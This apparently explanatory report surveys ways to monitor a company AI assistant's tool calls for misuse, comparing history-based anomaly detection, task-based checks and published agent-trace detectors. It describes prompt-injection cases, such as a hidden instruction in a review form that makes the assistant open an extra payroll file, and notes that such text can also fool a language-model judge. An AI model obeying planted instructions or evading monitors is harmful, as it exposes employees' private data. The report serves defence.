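In *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) start from the problem that people stop using software that reports too many unremarkable records as anomalies. Conditional anomaly detection flags only contextual anomalies, meaning behaviour that is improbable in its circumstances, so rare circumstances alone do not raise an alarm.

If x stands for the circumstances and y for the behaviour, the probability of seeing both is

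p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

An ordinary detector flags a low p(x, y), and a conditional one flags a low p(y|x). Suppose one session in 1,000 is a pension review for human resources, which usually requires the pension fund's accounts. Sales staff account for 90% of sessions and hardly ever need those accounts:

| Session that opens the pension accounts | p(x) | p(y\|x) | p(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension review | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
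| Sales | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

The two events are equally rare, so an ordinary detector would flag both or neither. A conditional detector would flag only the sales session.

The company has to decide which fields count as circumstances and which count as behaviour. For the assistant, the circumstances would be the principal, the task and the time of the request, and the behaviour would be the tool, the resource and the number of records. If the company treated the resource as a circumstance too, the detector might compare a salesperson's payroll reads with everybody else's payroll reads, and three would look normal. The circumstances must also be fields that an attacker can't choose, because an attacker who can label a session "pay review" can make payroll reads look normal.

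### Poisson tensor factorisation

Estimating p(y|x) directly would require enough data for every set of circumstances. Poisson tensor factorisation avoids this by describing all the combinations with a few hidden patterns. A tensor is an array of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. With 400 principals, 30 tools and 200 kinds of resource, the assistant's tensor has 2.4 million cells. Each cell holds the number of tool calls in a day for one combination of principal, tool and kind of resource, and most of these counts are zero.

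The model treats each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events happen in a period if their average rate is steady. If the expected count is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The expected count for principal p, tool t and resource r is a sum over R patterns:

λ(p, t, r) = Σ aⱼ(p) × bⱼ(t) × cⱼ(r), for j = 1 to R

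Here aⱼ(p) measures how strongly the principal takes part in pattern j, and bⱼ(t) and cⱼ(r) do the same for the tool and the resource. The model learns the patterns from the data. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) explains that in a model of logins, a pattern may turn out to represent a department. Users with a high score on that pattern log in often to the department's machines.

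With ten patterns, the model describes 2.4 million cells using 10 × (400 + 30 + 200) = 6,300 numbers. An auditor's expected use of a tool therefore depends partly on what other auditors do, much as in partial pooling, but the software finds the groups itself.

The software fits the model by starting with arbitrary positive numbers and repeatedly adjusting them to make the observed counts more probable. It maximises the log-likelihood, which, apart from a constant, is the sum of x ln λ − λ over all cells, where x is the observed count. The first term is zero in empty cells. The sum of λ over all cells can be calculated from the totals of a, b and c for each pattern, so the software does not have to process empty cells one by one, which makes the method practical for very sparse data.

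The anomaly score is an upper-tail p-value, the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed. A low p-value means an unusually high count.

### Three payroll reads for Alice

Suppose Alice works in sales and Bob in human resources, and the model has found two patterns:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 0.01 |
| Bob | 0.01 | 2 |
| Read tool | 1 | 1 |
| Customer records | 3 | 0.01 |
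| Payroll | 0.01 | 3 |

The expected numbers of payroll reads per day are:

Alice: 2 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.05

Bob: 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 + 2 × 1 × 3 ≈ 6

If the assistant reads payroll three times for Alice in one day, the p-value is about 0.00002. A pooled count for the agent would add Bob's usual six reads, making nine. The expected total is 6.05, and the probability of nine or more is about 0.16, so the pooled count would not look anomalous.

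A threshold of one in 740, which matches a z-score of 3 on a bell curve, gives these results:

| Payroll reads for Alice in a day | p-value | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | No |
| 2 | 0.0012 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00002 | Yes |

The pooled count would not trigger an alert until it reached 16. The combination model is much more sensitive, but Alice could still read one salary record a day without triggering an alert, because the model's expected rate for her is about one legitimate read every 20 days.

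The model can also handle people with more than one role, who don't fit well into a single peer group. An employee who splits their time between sales and human resources might have the factors (1, 1). The expected counts are then about three a day for customer records and three for payroll.

Time can be a fourth dimension, with its own factor for each pattern. If 5% of human resources reads happen at night, Bob's expected count is 5.7 by day and 0.3 at night. Three payroll reads have a p-value of 0.92 by day and 0.004 at night. The model should use the time of Bob's request rather than that of the tool call. Separate dimensions for the hour and the day of the week would multiply the number of cells by 168 but add only 31 parameters per pattern.

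A factor of exactly zero causes trouble. If Alice's expected count were zero, a single read would have a p-value of zero, however harmless it was. Most, Eren and colleagues (2023), in *Electrical Grid Anomaly Detection via Tensor Decomposition*, avoid this by mixing two models:

λ = 0.1 × λ(one pattern) + 0.9 × λ(R patterns)

A one-pattern model assumes that everyone divides their activity among the resources in the same proportions. If 2% of all the assistant's reads were from payroll, the model would predict about 0.12 payroll reads a day for Alice, who makes about six reads a day in total. The mixture would raise her expected count only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.057. But if Alice and Bob were the company's only employees, half of all reads would be from payroll. The mixture would then raise her expected count to 0.35, and three payroll reads would have a p-value of 0.005 instead of 0.00002.

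### Tests at Los Alamos

In *Poisson Factorization for Peer-Based Anomaly Detection*, Turcotte, Moore and colleagues tested the method on logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, modelling two dimensions at a time. One model covered users and the machines they logged in to, and the other users and the programs they ran. Such models come from recommender systems, which use the choices of similar customers to predict what a customer will choose.

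The researchers trained the models on one month of data and tested them on a second month, in which a red team used 91 known accounts. The researchers recorded only whether a user had used a machine or program, not how often. The login data covered 9,232 users and 12,750 machines, and only about 0.06% of the possible user-machine pairs appeared in the training month.

To rank the users, Turcotte and colleagues combined each user's p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all machines or programs. One very improbable login can produce a high total, and so can several that are only moderately improbable. These are the numbers of compromised accounts near the top of the ranking:

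| Users examined | Logins | Programs | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 22 |

A random list of 100 users would include about one compromised account, so finding 25 is a good result, but the other 66 ranked lower. Averaging the scores did worse than using logins alone. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that this red team left a clearer trace in logins because such exercises often involve stealing privileged accounts and moving from machine to machine. The result might have been the opposite for an attack that misused programs on a single machine.

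*ADSAGE* (2020) also used Los Alamos logins, and its results suggest that the computer a user logs in from is more informative than the one they log in to.

Eren, Moore and Alexandrov (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Anomalous Entity Detection via Poisson Tensor Factorization*, modelled several features together instead of averaging separate scores. They tested this on another set of Los Alamos logs and report that it detected the red team's logins better. They also combined the scores of individual logins to rank users, source devices and destination devices. An analyst could rank the assistant's principals or the files it opens in the same way.

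*Tensor Decomposition Methods for Cybersecurity* (Eren, 2024) lists three designs for such a tensor. The smallest has dimensions for the user, the source, the destination and whether the login succeeded. The next adds the hour, and the largest also adds the day. Eren reports that adding time made the model more certain. LANL's free software for the method, *pyCP_APR*, calculates the factors and p-values. Its documentation refers to a 2022 follow-up that applies the method to other detection problems and combines several models.

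A study by Most and colleagues measured the effect of extra dimensions, though in the laboratory's power grid rather than its logins. A control system regularly requests measurements from units in the substations. Each request specifies a unit, a number of measurements and a communication channel. The researchers trained their models on messages from January 2020, then simulated attacks against a background based on February's traffic, with about 1,000 bad messages among 130,000.

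In one simulation, the attacker knew valid values for each field but not which combinations were normal. This resembles a thief who has the assistant's key and a list of its tools but doesn't know who uses them for what. The average p-values were:

| Dimensions modelled together | Attack messages | Normal messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unit, number of measurements | 0.572 | 0.999 |
| Unit, channel | 0.413 | 0.999 |
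| Unit, number of measurements, channel | 0.245 | 1.000 |
| Unit, number of measurements, time since last request | 0.184 | 0.802 |
| All four | 0.061 | 0.731 |

The model with all four dimensions gave attack messages the lowest p-values, because a combination can be wrong even when every pair of values in it is common. But adding time also lowered the p-values of normal messages, which could cause more false alarms, though the averages don't show how many. The researchers also used some of their simulated attacks to choose the number of patterns, which a company without examples of attacks couldn't do.

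### Predicting plausible links

A login log can also be treated as a graph whose points are accounts and computers and whose links are logins. Link prediction estimates how likely each new link is, and a detector flags the least likely ones. *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (Larroche, 2025) includes tensor factorisation among the link prediction methods. Like the other simpler methods, it gives each point a list of numbers and multiplies the lists to score a link. Graph neural networks can learn more complicated relationships from the surrounding links.

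Most of this research tries to detect lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one computer uses it to reach others. Larroche's detector, UltraLMD++, calculates the anomaly score of a link between u and v as

s = −ln(min{p(v|u), p(u|v)})

(The full formula also includes the type of link.) The first probability measures how plausible the destination is for this source, and the second measures how plausible the source is for this destination. In the two-person example, payroll accounts for 0.05 of Alice's 6.05 expected reads, and Alice accounts for the same share of expected payroll reads. Using shares like these as the probabilities gives her payroll link a score of 4.8 and her customer records link a score of about 0.01.

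The detector also accounts for time by scoring each link twice, once against all past activity and once against the past periods most similar to the current one, and averaging the two scores. A login that is normal on a Monday afternoon can therefore look odd on a Saturday night. But a link that appears in both histories gets a score of zero, so if Alice's first payroll read goes unnoticed, later reads may look normal.

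Larroche tested UltraLMD++ on logs that Los Alamos released in 2015. The logs cover 58 days and contain about 1.65 billion events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers, according to *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (2024). An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious links in every hour, or 240 a day, would have found 17.9% of the red team's distinct links. Larroche argues that finding a few links can be enough, because an intrusion usually involves several and an investigator can trace the rest.

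Other published results looked much better until Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, repeated the tests. Earlier researchers had removed many harmless events before testing. Some kept only logins that used the same protocol as the red team, and one team dropped a random selection of users whose accounts were never compromised. A security team couldn't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which accounts or protocols an attacker will use. Larroche put all remote logins from the test period back in, which gave 702 malicious events among about 370 million:

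| Detector | AUROC, retest | Average precision, original | Average precision, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 98.4% | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| Euler | 98.0% | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Pikachu | 78.3% | Not reported | 0.00% |

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious event above a random harmless one. Average precision is the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over different alert thresholds. Argus has a high AUROC, but a typical malicious event ranks below nearly six million harmless ones, or 1.6% of them. Almost all of the malicious logins came from one computer in a single simulated intrusion, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

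A company assistant could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a million of its 2.4 million combinations each have an expected count of 0.0001 per day. Each would have a p-value of 0.0001 and happen about once in 27 years, but about 100 of them would happen every day. An improbable combination is therefore weak evidence of misuse by itself. *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (2019), which tested a graph method on 78 users with high privileges, recommends using the method as one part of a larger system that correlates several signals.

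### One request, many tool calls

None of these experiments used logs from an AI agent. An agent's records have a similar structure, in which principals take the place of users, and tools and resources take the place of machines. The counts may behave differently, though, because the Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent, and an agent can make many calls for a single request.

Suppose Alice has a legitimate reason to request payroll data once every 60 days, and the assistant reads three records each time. Her average is 0.05 reads a day, as in the example. The Poisson model gives three reads in a day a probability of 0.00002, but the true probability is about 0.017, more than 800 times as high. Counting sessions instead of tool calls would reduce this error. Recording only whether something happened that day, as Turcotte and colleagues did over a month, would also help,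 but the detector would miss a jump from three records to 300.

### New people, new tools and new versions

The number of patterns affects every score. With one pattern, the model would predict that Alice reads payroll three times a day, as if she and Bob did the same job. With too many, it would fit chance details of the training data and lose the benefit of sharing data between colleagues. Turcotte and colleagues chose the number that best predicted a small held-out part of the normal data, which gave 10 patterns for logins and 50 for programs. Most and colleagues chose 47 patterns for their three-dimensional model without time, but only 5 for each of the two models with time. A company would have to choose again whenever it changed the dimensions.

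New employees and tools have no factors at first. The company could give a new salesperson the average factors of the sales department, and a replacement tool could start with the factors of the tool it replaces. A new kind of tool has no obvious source of factors. Turcotte and colleagues tested only users, machines and programs that had appeared in the training month, so their results don't show how well the method handles new ones. They also note that recommender systems struggle with items that only one person uses, which were common in their data.

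An update to the agent causes false alerts here, as it does with separate baselines. If a new version doubles Alice's expected customer reads from 6 to 12, she will reach the old alert point of 16 reads on about 16% of days. If all 400 employees had similar counts, the security team would get about 60 false alerts a day from this change alone.

If every kind of read has doubled, the company can correct all the expected counts just by changing the read tool's factors from (1, 1) to (2, 2). But if the new version searches where the old one read files, or needs different resources for the same task, the company has to retrain the model on new data. Until it has enough, it must either accept more false alerts or raise the threshold. Any misuse in the new data may also become part of the patterns the model learns.

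A model can become outdated even without a sudden change. In Larroche's 2025 test, the highest scores from Argus rose gradually after training, a sign that what it had learned as normal no longer matched current activity. UltraLMD++ showed no such drift. It uses a network pre-trained on general knowledge graphs and updates its record of past links instead of retraining. This approach might suit agents whose software changes often, though it would still need some history with the new version.

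### Explaining an alert

Eren presents tensor factorisation as easier to interpret than popular machine-learning models whose workings are hidden. The example supports this, because an analyst can see that Alice's expected payroll count is 0.02 from the sales pattern plus 0.03 from the human resources pattern. But an example in LANL's software documentation uses 45 patterns, which makes each expected count a sum of 45 products. The analyst can list the people and resources with the highest factors in each pattern, but a pattern may mix two departments or match no recognisable job. Retraining can also rearrange the patterns, so earlier explanations may no longer apply.

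It may be more useful to give the analyst facts they can check in the log, for example that nobody in sales has read payroll this quarter. That would also give Alice something specific to challenge if the alert were wrong.

### Misuse inside a normal combination

Suppose Bob has read six payroll records for a pay review, then asks for a seventh to find out what his neighbour earns. The model would not flag this request, because the user, tool, resource and time are all normal and the probability of seven or more reads is 0.39.

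Replacing "payroll" with 400 individual salary files would not help. If Bob's work covers all of them equally, his expected count for each file is 0.015 a day, and his neighbour's file gets the same score as any other. Adding the employee's department would help only if Bob normally deals with some departments and not others.

A prompt injection like the one in the supplier's brochure can also stay within normal combinations, because the assistant reads documents, searches for customers and sends emails for the same salesperson every day. Adding the recipient's address as a dimension could reveal an email to an unfamiliar company, but salespeople often write to new customers. The evidence that something is wrong is that the salesperson asked only for a summary.

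## Can an action be judged by its task instead of by past behaviour?

A detector can check whether an action serves what the principal asked for, instead of estimating how common the action is. It can then accept a new action that the task calls for and treat a routine one as suspicious if the task doesn't call for it.

### Reasons for opening a patient's record

Hospitals have long had a similar problem. Their staff treat new patients every week, so a nurse who opens a patient's record for the first time is usually doing her job. Hospitals also can't restrict access tightly, because a doctor who can't open a record in an emergency may be unable to treat the patient properly. Many therefore give staff broad access and check the logs afterwards.

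In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed looking for a reason for each access to a patient's record. They observed that the reason is often elsewhere in the hospital's database. For example, the appointments table may show that the patient had an appointment with the doctor who opened the record. An explanation has to connect the patient to the person who opened the record, so an appointment with somebody else isn't enough.

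One rule can explain many accesses. For the company assistant, a rule about pay reviews might look like this:

```sql
SELECT c.call_id
FROM tool_calls c, pay_reviews r
WHERE c.file_owner = r.employee
  AND r.officer = c.principal
  AND c.time BETWEEN r.opened AND r.closed
```

The query lists every tool call that opened an employee's file for the officer who was reviewing that employee's pay at the time. A call that no rule covers has no explanation, and somebody may need to look at it. The time limits need care because a doctor might see a patient but write the note 24 hours later, an example Fabbri gives in Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*.

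Fabbri and LeFevre tested such rules on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They measured some of the shares on the seventh day only, after using the first six to find out who worked together:

| Accesses | Reasons allowed | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | The user's own appointment, visit or document, or an earlier access | 90% |
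| All, seventh day | The same, plus colleagues' appointments, visits and documents | Over 94% |
| First by this user | The user's own appointment, visit or document | 11% |
| First by this user, seventh day | The same, plus laboratory, medication and X-ray records | 34% |
| First by this user, seventh day | The same, plus colleagues' records | 73% |

The 94% depends heavily on repeat accesses, which made up most of the log. An earlier access is a weak reason for a later one, because if an employee opened a record out of curiosity on Monday, that access would explain opening it again on Tuesday. First accesses are harder to explain, and direct links explained only a minority of them.

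Colleagues' records helped so much because an appointment lists the doctor but not the nurse who assists. Fabbri and LeFevre grouped people who opened the same patients' records. These groups worked better than department codes because doctors and nurses in the same clinic often had different codes and medical students changed departments regularly.

With broader groups, the rules also explain accesses that have no real reason. To measure this, the researchers added as many random pairs of users and patients as there were real accesses. With the broadest groups and the records of appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the accesses that the rules explained were real. Adding the laboratory, medication and X-ray records reduced this to 66%, so the rules explained about one random pair for every two real accesses.

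The log had no labelled misuse, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the unexplained accesses were improper. The unexplained 6% of the week's 4.5 million accesses still came to 270,000, far too many for anyone to read. Many were by staff who help every department, such as nurses who set up intravenous drips, and were unexplained because the data didn't record whom those staff had treated. In a follow-up, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2012) added patients' diagnoses as possible reasons for an access, so that compliance officers would have fewer to review.

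### Two payroll reads

For the company assistant, judging an action by past behaviour and judging it by its task can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose Dana manages a sales team and has had 600 sessions with the assistant, none of which involved payroll. The finance department asks her to confirm that eight members of her team received their commissions, and gives her a week's access to their payroll records. She passes the job to the assistant, which reads all eight people's records.

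Dana has never done this before, and neither have her colleagues in sales. If the combination model predicts 0.05 payroll reads a day for her, as it did for Alice, it gives eight reads a probability of less than one in a trillion. But the finance department's request lists the same eight people, so the task fully explains the reads.

Suppose Bob asks the assistant to prepare a pay review for six engineers. One of the review forms contains a hidden instruction to include the sales director's salary, so the assistant opens a seventh payroll file. Seven payroll reads in a day are normal for Bob, so a monitor can tell that the seventh is wrong only by checking it against the list of engineers.

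| Action | Compared with history | Compared with task |
|---|---|---|
| Eight payroll reads for Dana | Extremely unusual | All eight people are on the list |
| Seventh payroll read for Bob | Normal | The sales director isn't on the list |

A company can check these two cases by comparing lists if the log links each tool call to its task. But most requests don't come with a list, so software has to interpret the request or learn from examples of similar work to decide whether "summarise this brochure" calls for a customer search.

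### Learning which steps belong together

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a system that learns from an agent's traces, or sequences of tool calls. One of their test agents takes a patient's description of symptoms and recommends hospital departments. TraceAegis checks it as follows:

1. It assigns each tool a level, based on where the tool appears in normal traces. Looking up symptom keywords comes before recommending a department, which comes before fetching that department's checklist. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level.
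2. It splits each trace into short units with one tool from each level. A trace that fetches both checklists becomes two units.
3. A language model turns the units into rules with conditions, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and flags any unit it has not seen before. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks their conditions. A trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

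The other test agent submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The researchers collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contained new and malicious sequences. The rest had familiar sequences but illogical contents, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

The paper reports scores of 0.93 and 0.96 for F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of bad traces that the detector finds. The paper's text gives the higher score to purchasing, but its detailed results give it to the medical agent. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model:

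| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of DeepSeek-V3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical referral | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.850 |
| Purchasing | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.842 |

The learned rules helped, but precision would be much lower in an office, where bad sessions are rare. Judging by the figures, each test included about 300 normal traces, and TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of them for the medical agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. At those rates, the company assistant's 2,000 daily sessions would produce roughly 70 to 140 false alerts a day. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences that testers had planted.

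TraceAegis uses only the tool-call log, not the user's request, so it checks whether the steps fit each other, based on patterns learned from past traces. It can compare the symptoms with the department, for example, because the agent passes the symptoms to a tool. Dana's payroll reads would probably set off an alert, because the assistant had never done that kind of work for sales. The seventh file in Bob's pay review might pass, because the sequence and purpose would look like those for the other six.

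Both test agents also follow fixed workflows. Without the levels, F1 for the medical agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756, so the method depends on a stable order to learn. It suits an agent that processes invoices better than an office assistant that gets a new kind of request every day.

### Comparing the steps with the request

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, makes the request part of the model. Trajectory Guard has two small neural networks. One converts the request into a list of 128 numbers, and the other reads the agent's steps in order and produces a second list of the same length. Training moves the two lists closer together if they belong to the same session and further apart if they don't. The model minimises

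max(0, d(request, own steps) − d(request, other steps) + 1) + 0.5 × E

where d is the distance between two lists and "other steps" come from a different session. The first term reaches zero when the other session's steps are at least one unit further from the request than its own steps are. E is the error the network makes when it tries to reconstruct the original steps from their 128 numbers. A large error suggests that the sequence is unlike those in the training data.

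Advani trained the model on 5,752 normal sequences and chose the alert threshold using artificial faults. For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into other sequences. In one example, a customer wants to change a phone contract, and the altered sequence also includes a search for new apps to download. The F1 score was 0.88 on one collection of sequences and 0.94 on the other. Precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 5% of the normal sequences.

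The model also detected 86% of 3,802 attacks from a security benchmark called RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failures from a collection called Who&When. But neither outside test included normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

The model's F1 on a validation set was 0.82 with only the comparison between request and steps, 0.75 with only the reconstruction, and 0.92 with both. The two kinds of evidence therefore complement each other, although the reconstruction reflects normal sequences in general rather than one principal's habits. F1 fell from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten, because the model has to compress every sequence into 128 numbers, whatever its length.

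An alert about a whole session doesn't show an investigator where the problem is. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to identify the first faulty step, so that an agent could also return to the point just before it and try again. They copied more than 30,000 good sessions and added a fault to each copy, such as a wrong tool, a pointless loop or continuing after the task was finished. A language model then wrote the rest of each copy as if the fault had happened.

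TrajAD's F1, averaged over the normal and faulty classes, was 81.8%. It identified both the faulty step and what was wrong with it in 53.8% of cases, while none of the general-purpose models it was compared with reached 10%. The test sessions were not in the training data, but they came from the same 13 tasks.

The researchers then left a whole domain out of training, in which the agent acts in a simulated physical setting, and tested the model on it. F1 was 83.1%, almost as good as for a model trained on the domain, but the share of faults it located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The ability to recognise that something has gone wrong seems to transfer to new work better than the ability to find where. All of these faults were mistakes rather than misuse. Misuse may involve no faulty step, for example when an employee asks for a neighbour's salary and the assistant finds it efficiently.

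### Recognising the task instead of the attack

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much a detector relies on having seen a task before. The main experiment used 605 harmless sessions by eight language models and 3,797 sessions in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, output or both. The sessions came from RAS-Eval, the benchmark that supplied most of Advani's outside attacks. RAS-Eval has 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching a database.

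One set of features consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a number calculated from the arguments. That number shows whether two calls had the same arguments, but not what the arguments meant. The other set used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and responses.

Zavrak also divided the data in two ways. A random split put sessions for the same task into both the training and the test data. A task-disjoint split kept them apart, so every task in the test was new to the detector. These are the AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

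| Features | New tasks | Tasks shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Without content | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

Without content, the detector lost 0.258 of its 0.398 advantage over chance when tested on new tasks, or about two thirds. With content, it lost about one fifth. The attacks were of the same kinds in both tests, so the detector had probably learned to recognise tasks.

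Suppose attackers had interfered with 95% of the calendar sessions in the training data but only 60% of the database sessions. A detector could recognise calendar sessions from their tool names alone, score them all higher, and do well on a random split without learning anything about attacks. This shortcut fails when the test contains only new tasks.

Similarly, a behavioural baseline that seems to capture an agent's normal behaviour may mainly reflect the tasks the agent did last month, so a harmless new task looks like an anomaly. The evidence for this is indirect, because Zavrak's detectors were trained on labelled attacks, while a baseline is built from ordinary activity. It still gives companies a reason to record each session's task and compare the session with others of the same kind. Sharing principals between the training and test data may inflate results in the same way.

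The kind of model mattered less than the features. On new tasks, a method that combines many decision trees scored 0.975 with the content features, while the graph neural networks scored between 0.89 and 0.92. The tree method caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions, which would mean about 140 false alerts a day for the company assistant. Zavrak also pre-trained a network on harmless sessions and refined it with labelled ones, but without the content features it scored 0.51, no better than chance.

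Small changes were hard to detect even when the content of calls was used. In one run, a graph network detected 87% of the attacks that altered both inputs and outputs, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered inputs alone. Replacing one file name with another barely changes the meaning of a call, but it could lead the company assistant to use Sam's file instead of Hannah's. ATBench, another collection, has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, and no method scored above 0.79 on it.

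The high scores on RAS-Eval may also be inflated. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so a detector that reads content could have scored well partly by recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak found no sign that the content-free features could identify the model, but could not rule this out for the embeddings. Reading content also raises a privacy concern, because the detector has to process whatever is in the files and emails.

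### Vague requests and misled judges

A task check can only be as precise as the task. "Tidy up old contacts" might justify archiving ten duplicates or deleting 300 customers. If the assistant first listed what it planned to delete and the user approved the list, the detector could compare the tool calls with that list. But if the assistant asked for approval before every small job, people would soon approve without reading.

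*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues) analysed 20.5 million accesses to patient records at a hospital in Buenos Aires. Rules based on appointments, referrals and wards covered 85% of them. For the other 15%, staff had to choose a reason from a menu or type one. Of the typed reasons, 52% were nonsense or abbreviations with no clear meaning. Staff typed fewer reasons in the second half of the study, and the researchers suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks.

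An assistant has an advantage here because people must tell it what they want before it can act. But if the company also asked them to select a purpose, many would probably choose whichever option was quickest, and an attacker would choose a plausible one.

If the detector uses a language model as a judge, the hidden line in the brochure that misleads the assistant can also mislead the judge. The line might add that the salesperson has already approved the customer search, and a judge that reads the whole brochure could accept this as true. TraceAegis has this weakness because its language model receives the tools' responses when it works out the conditions of each step.

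The company could show the judge only the user's request and the tool calls, without the tools' responses. That removes most of the attacker's text, though some could still reach the judge through the calls' arguments, for example in the body of an email. It also removes useful evidence. If the user asks the assistant to follow the steps in an attached checklist, the judge needs the checklist to know which steps are legitimate. The judge would also have little chance of noticing attacks that alter only the tools' responses, 82% of which the detector found in Zavrak's single run.

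Small models such as Trajectory Guard don't follow written instructions, so a sentence telling them to approve everything affects them only as any other text would. An attacker could still try wording that makes bad steps look close to the request.

### Cost and delay

Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it can help an investigation but can't stop the assistant from sending an email. To prevent harm, a detector has to check each tool call before the assistant carries it out, which takes time.

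Advani measured 32 milliseconds per check for Trajectory Guard on a graphics processor and between 557 and 892 milliseconds for four language models. Trajectory Guard would therefore add about a third of a second to a session with ten tool calls, and a language model would add six to nine seconds. Either delay is tolerable in a two-minute session. The cost may matter more, because each of the assistant's 20,000 daily tool calls would need a judgement.

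A company could run the small model on every call and send only the flagged ones to a language model. If the small model flags 5% of 20,000 daily calls, the language model has to judge 1,000 a day. This saves money, but attacks that the small model misses never reach the language model. It may therefore be worth having the language model also judge every call that is hard to undo, such as a deletion or an email to an outside address.

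### When the request is the misuse

All the methods that start from the request assume that the request is legitimate. Suppose a thief signs in with a salesperson's password and asks the assistant to export the contact details of 100 customers. The assistant reads 100 records and produces the file. Each step fits the request. Only the salesperson's history shows the problem, because a normal sales session reads about ten records.

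The hospital rules instead look for a reason in a record that somebody else made, or that the user made for another purpose, so they don't rely on what the user claims. If Bob asks for his neighbour's salary, the action fits his request and his history, but the table of pay reviews doesn't include the neighbour. The company should use such records wherever it has them. It has none for most office work, since nobody keeps a list of the customers a salesperson may need to look up this week. In those cases history may be the only evidence against a dishonest request.

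An invented example shows what each check contributes. Suppose the history check and the task check each flag 2% of harmless sessions, independently of each other. History flags 40% of prompt injections and 40% of dishonest requests. The task check flags 80% of injections, but only 2% of dishonest requests, because the assistant does what the dishonest person asked. For 2,000 sessions a day, the results are:

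| Alert if | False alerts a day | Injections found | Dishonest requests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| History flags the session | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Task check flags the session | 40 | 80% | 2% |
| Either flags it | 79 | 88% | 41% |
| Both flag it | 0.8 | 32% | 0.8% |

Requiring both flags almost eliminates false alerts, but it also lets nearly every dishonest request through. Accepting either flag finds the most misuse and doubles the work. A better approach is to rank sessions by how likely they are to be bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a session is misuse of type i, rather than harmless, are

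prior odds of i × P(h | i)/P(h | harmless) × P(t | i)/P(t | harmless)

where h is the result of the history check and t is the result of the task check. The formula assumes that the two results are independent within each type of session. It treats injections and dishonest requests separately because fitting the request is evidence against an injection but says nothing about whether the request was honest.

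Suppose one session in 4,000 is an injection and one in 4,000 is a dishonest request. Adding the odds for the two types gives:

| History | Task | Chance of misuse | More likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Doesn't fit | 1 in 6 | Injection |
| Usual | Doesn't fit | 1 in 160 | Injection |
| Unusual | Fits | 1 in 170 | Dishonest request |
| Usual | Fits | 1 in 5,400 | Dishonest request |

The assistant could stop and ask for confirmation when both checks flag an action. If only the task check flags it, an analyst should look for planted instructions in the documents the assistant read. If only the history check flags it, the analyst should find out whether the principal really made the request and why. Dana's payroll reads would be in this group, and a call to the finance department would resolve the question.

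In practice the checks won't be fully independent. Both the baseline and a model trained on past tasks are likely to flag a harmless but unfamiliar task, so sessions with two flags will include more false alerts than the table shows. The company would also have to estimate the rates from its own sessions, which may include very few confirmed cases of misuse.

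## What do today's products and draft standards do?

Exabeam, Securonix and Microsoft sell behavioural monitoring for AI agents. Their products rely mainly on history, usually the agent's rather than that of the person it is serving. A proposed common log format for such products has the same limitation.

TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an Exabeam executive, reports that Gartner considers this kind of monitoring to be at an early stage. The three companies' descriptions explain what their products measure, but they give no detection rates or false alarm rates and cite no independent tests, so they don't show how well the products work.

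### Exabeam's three kinds of agent

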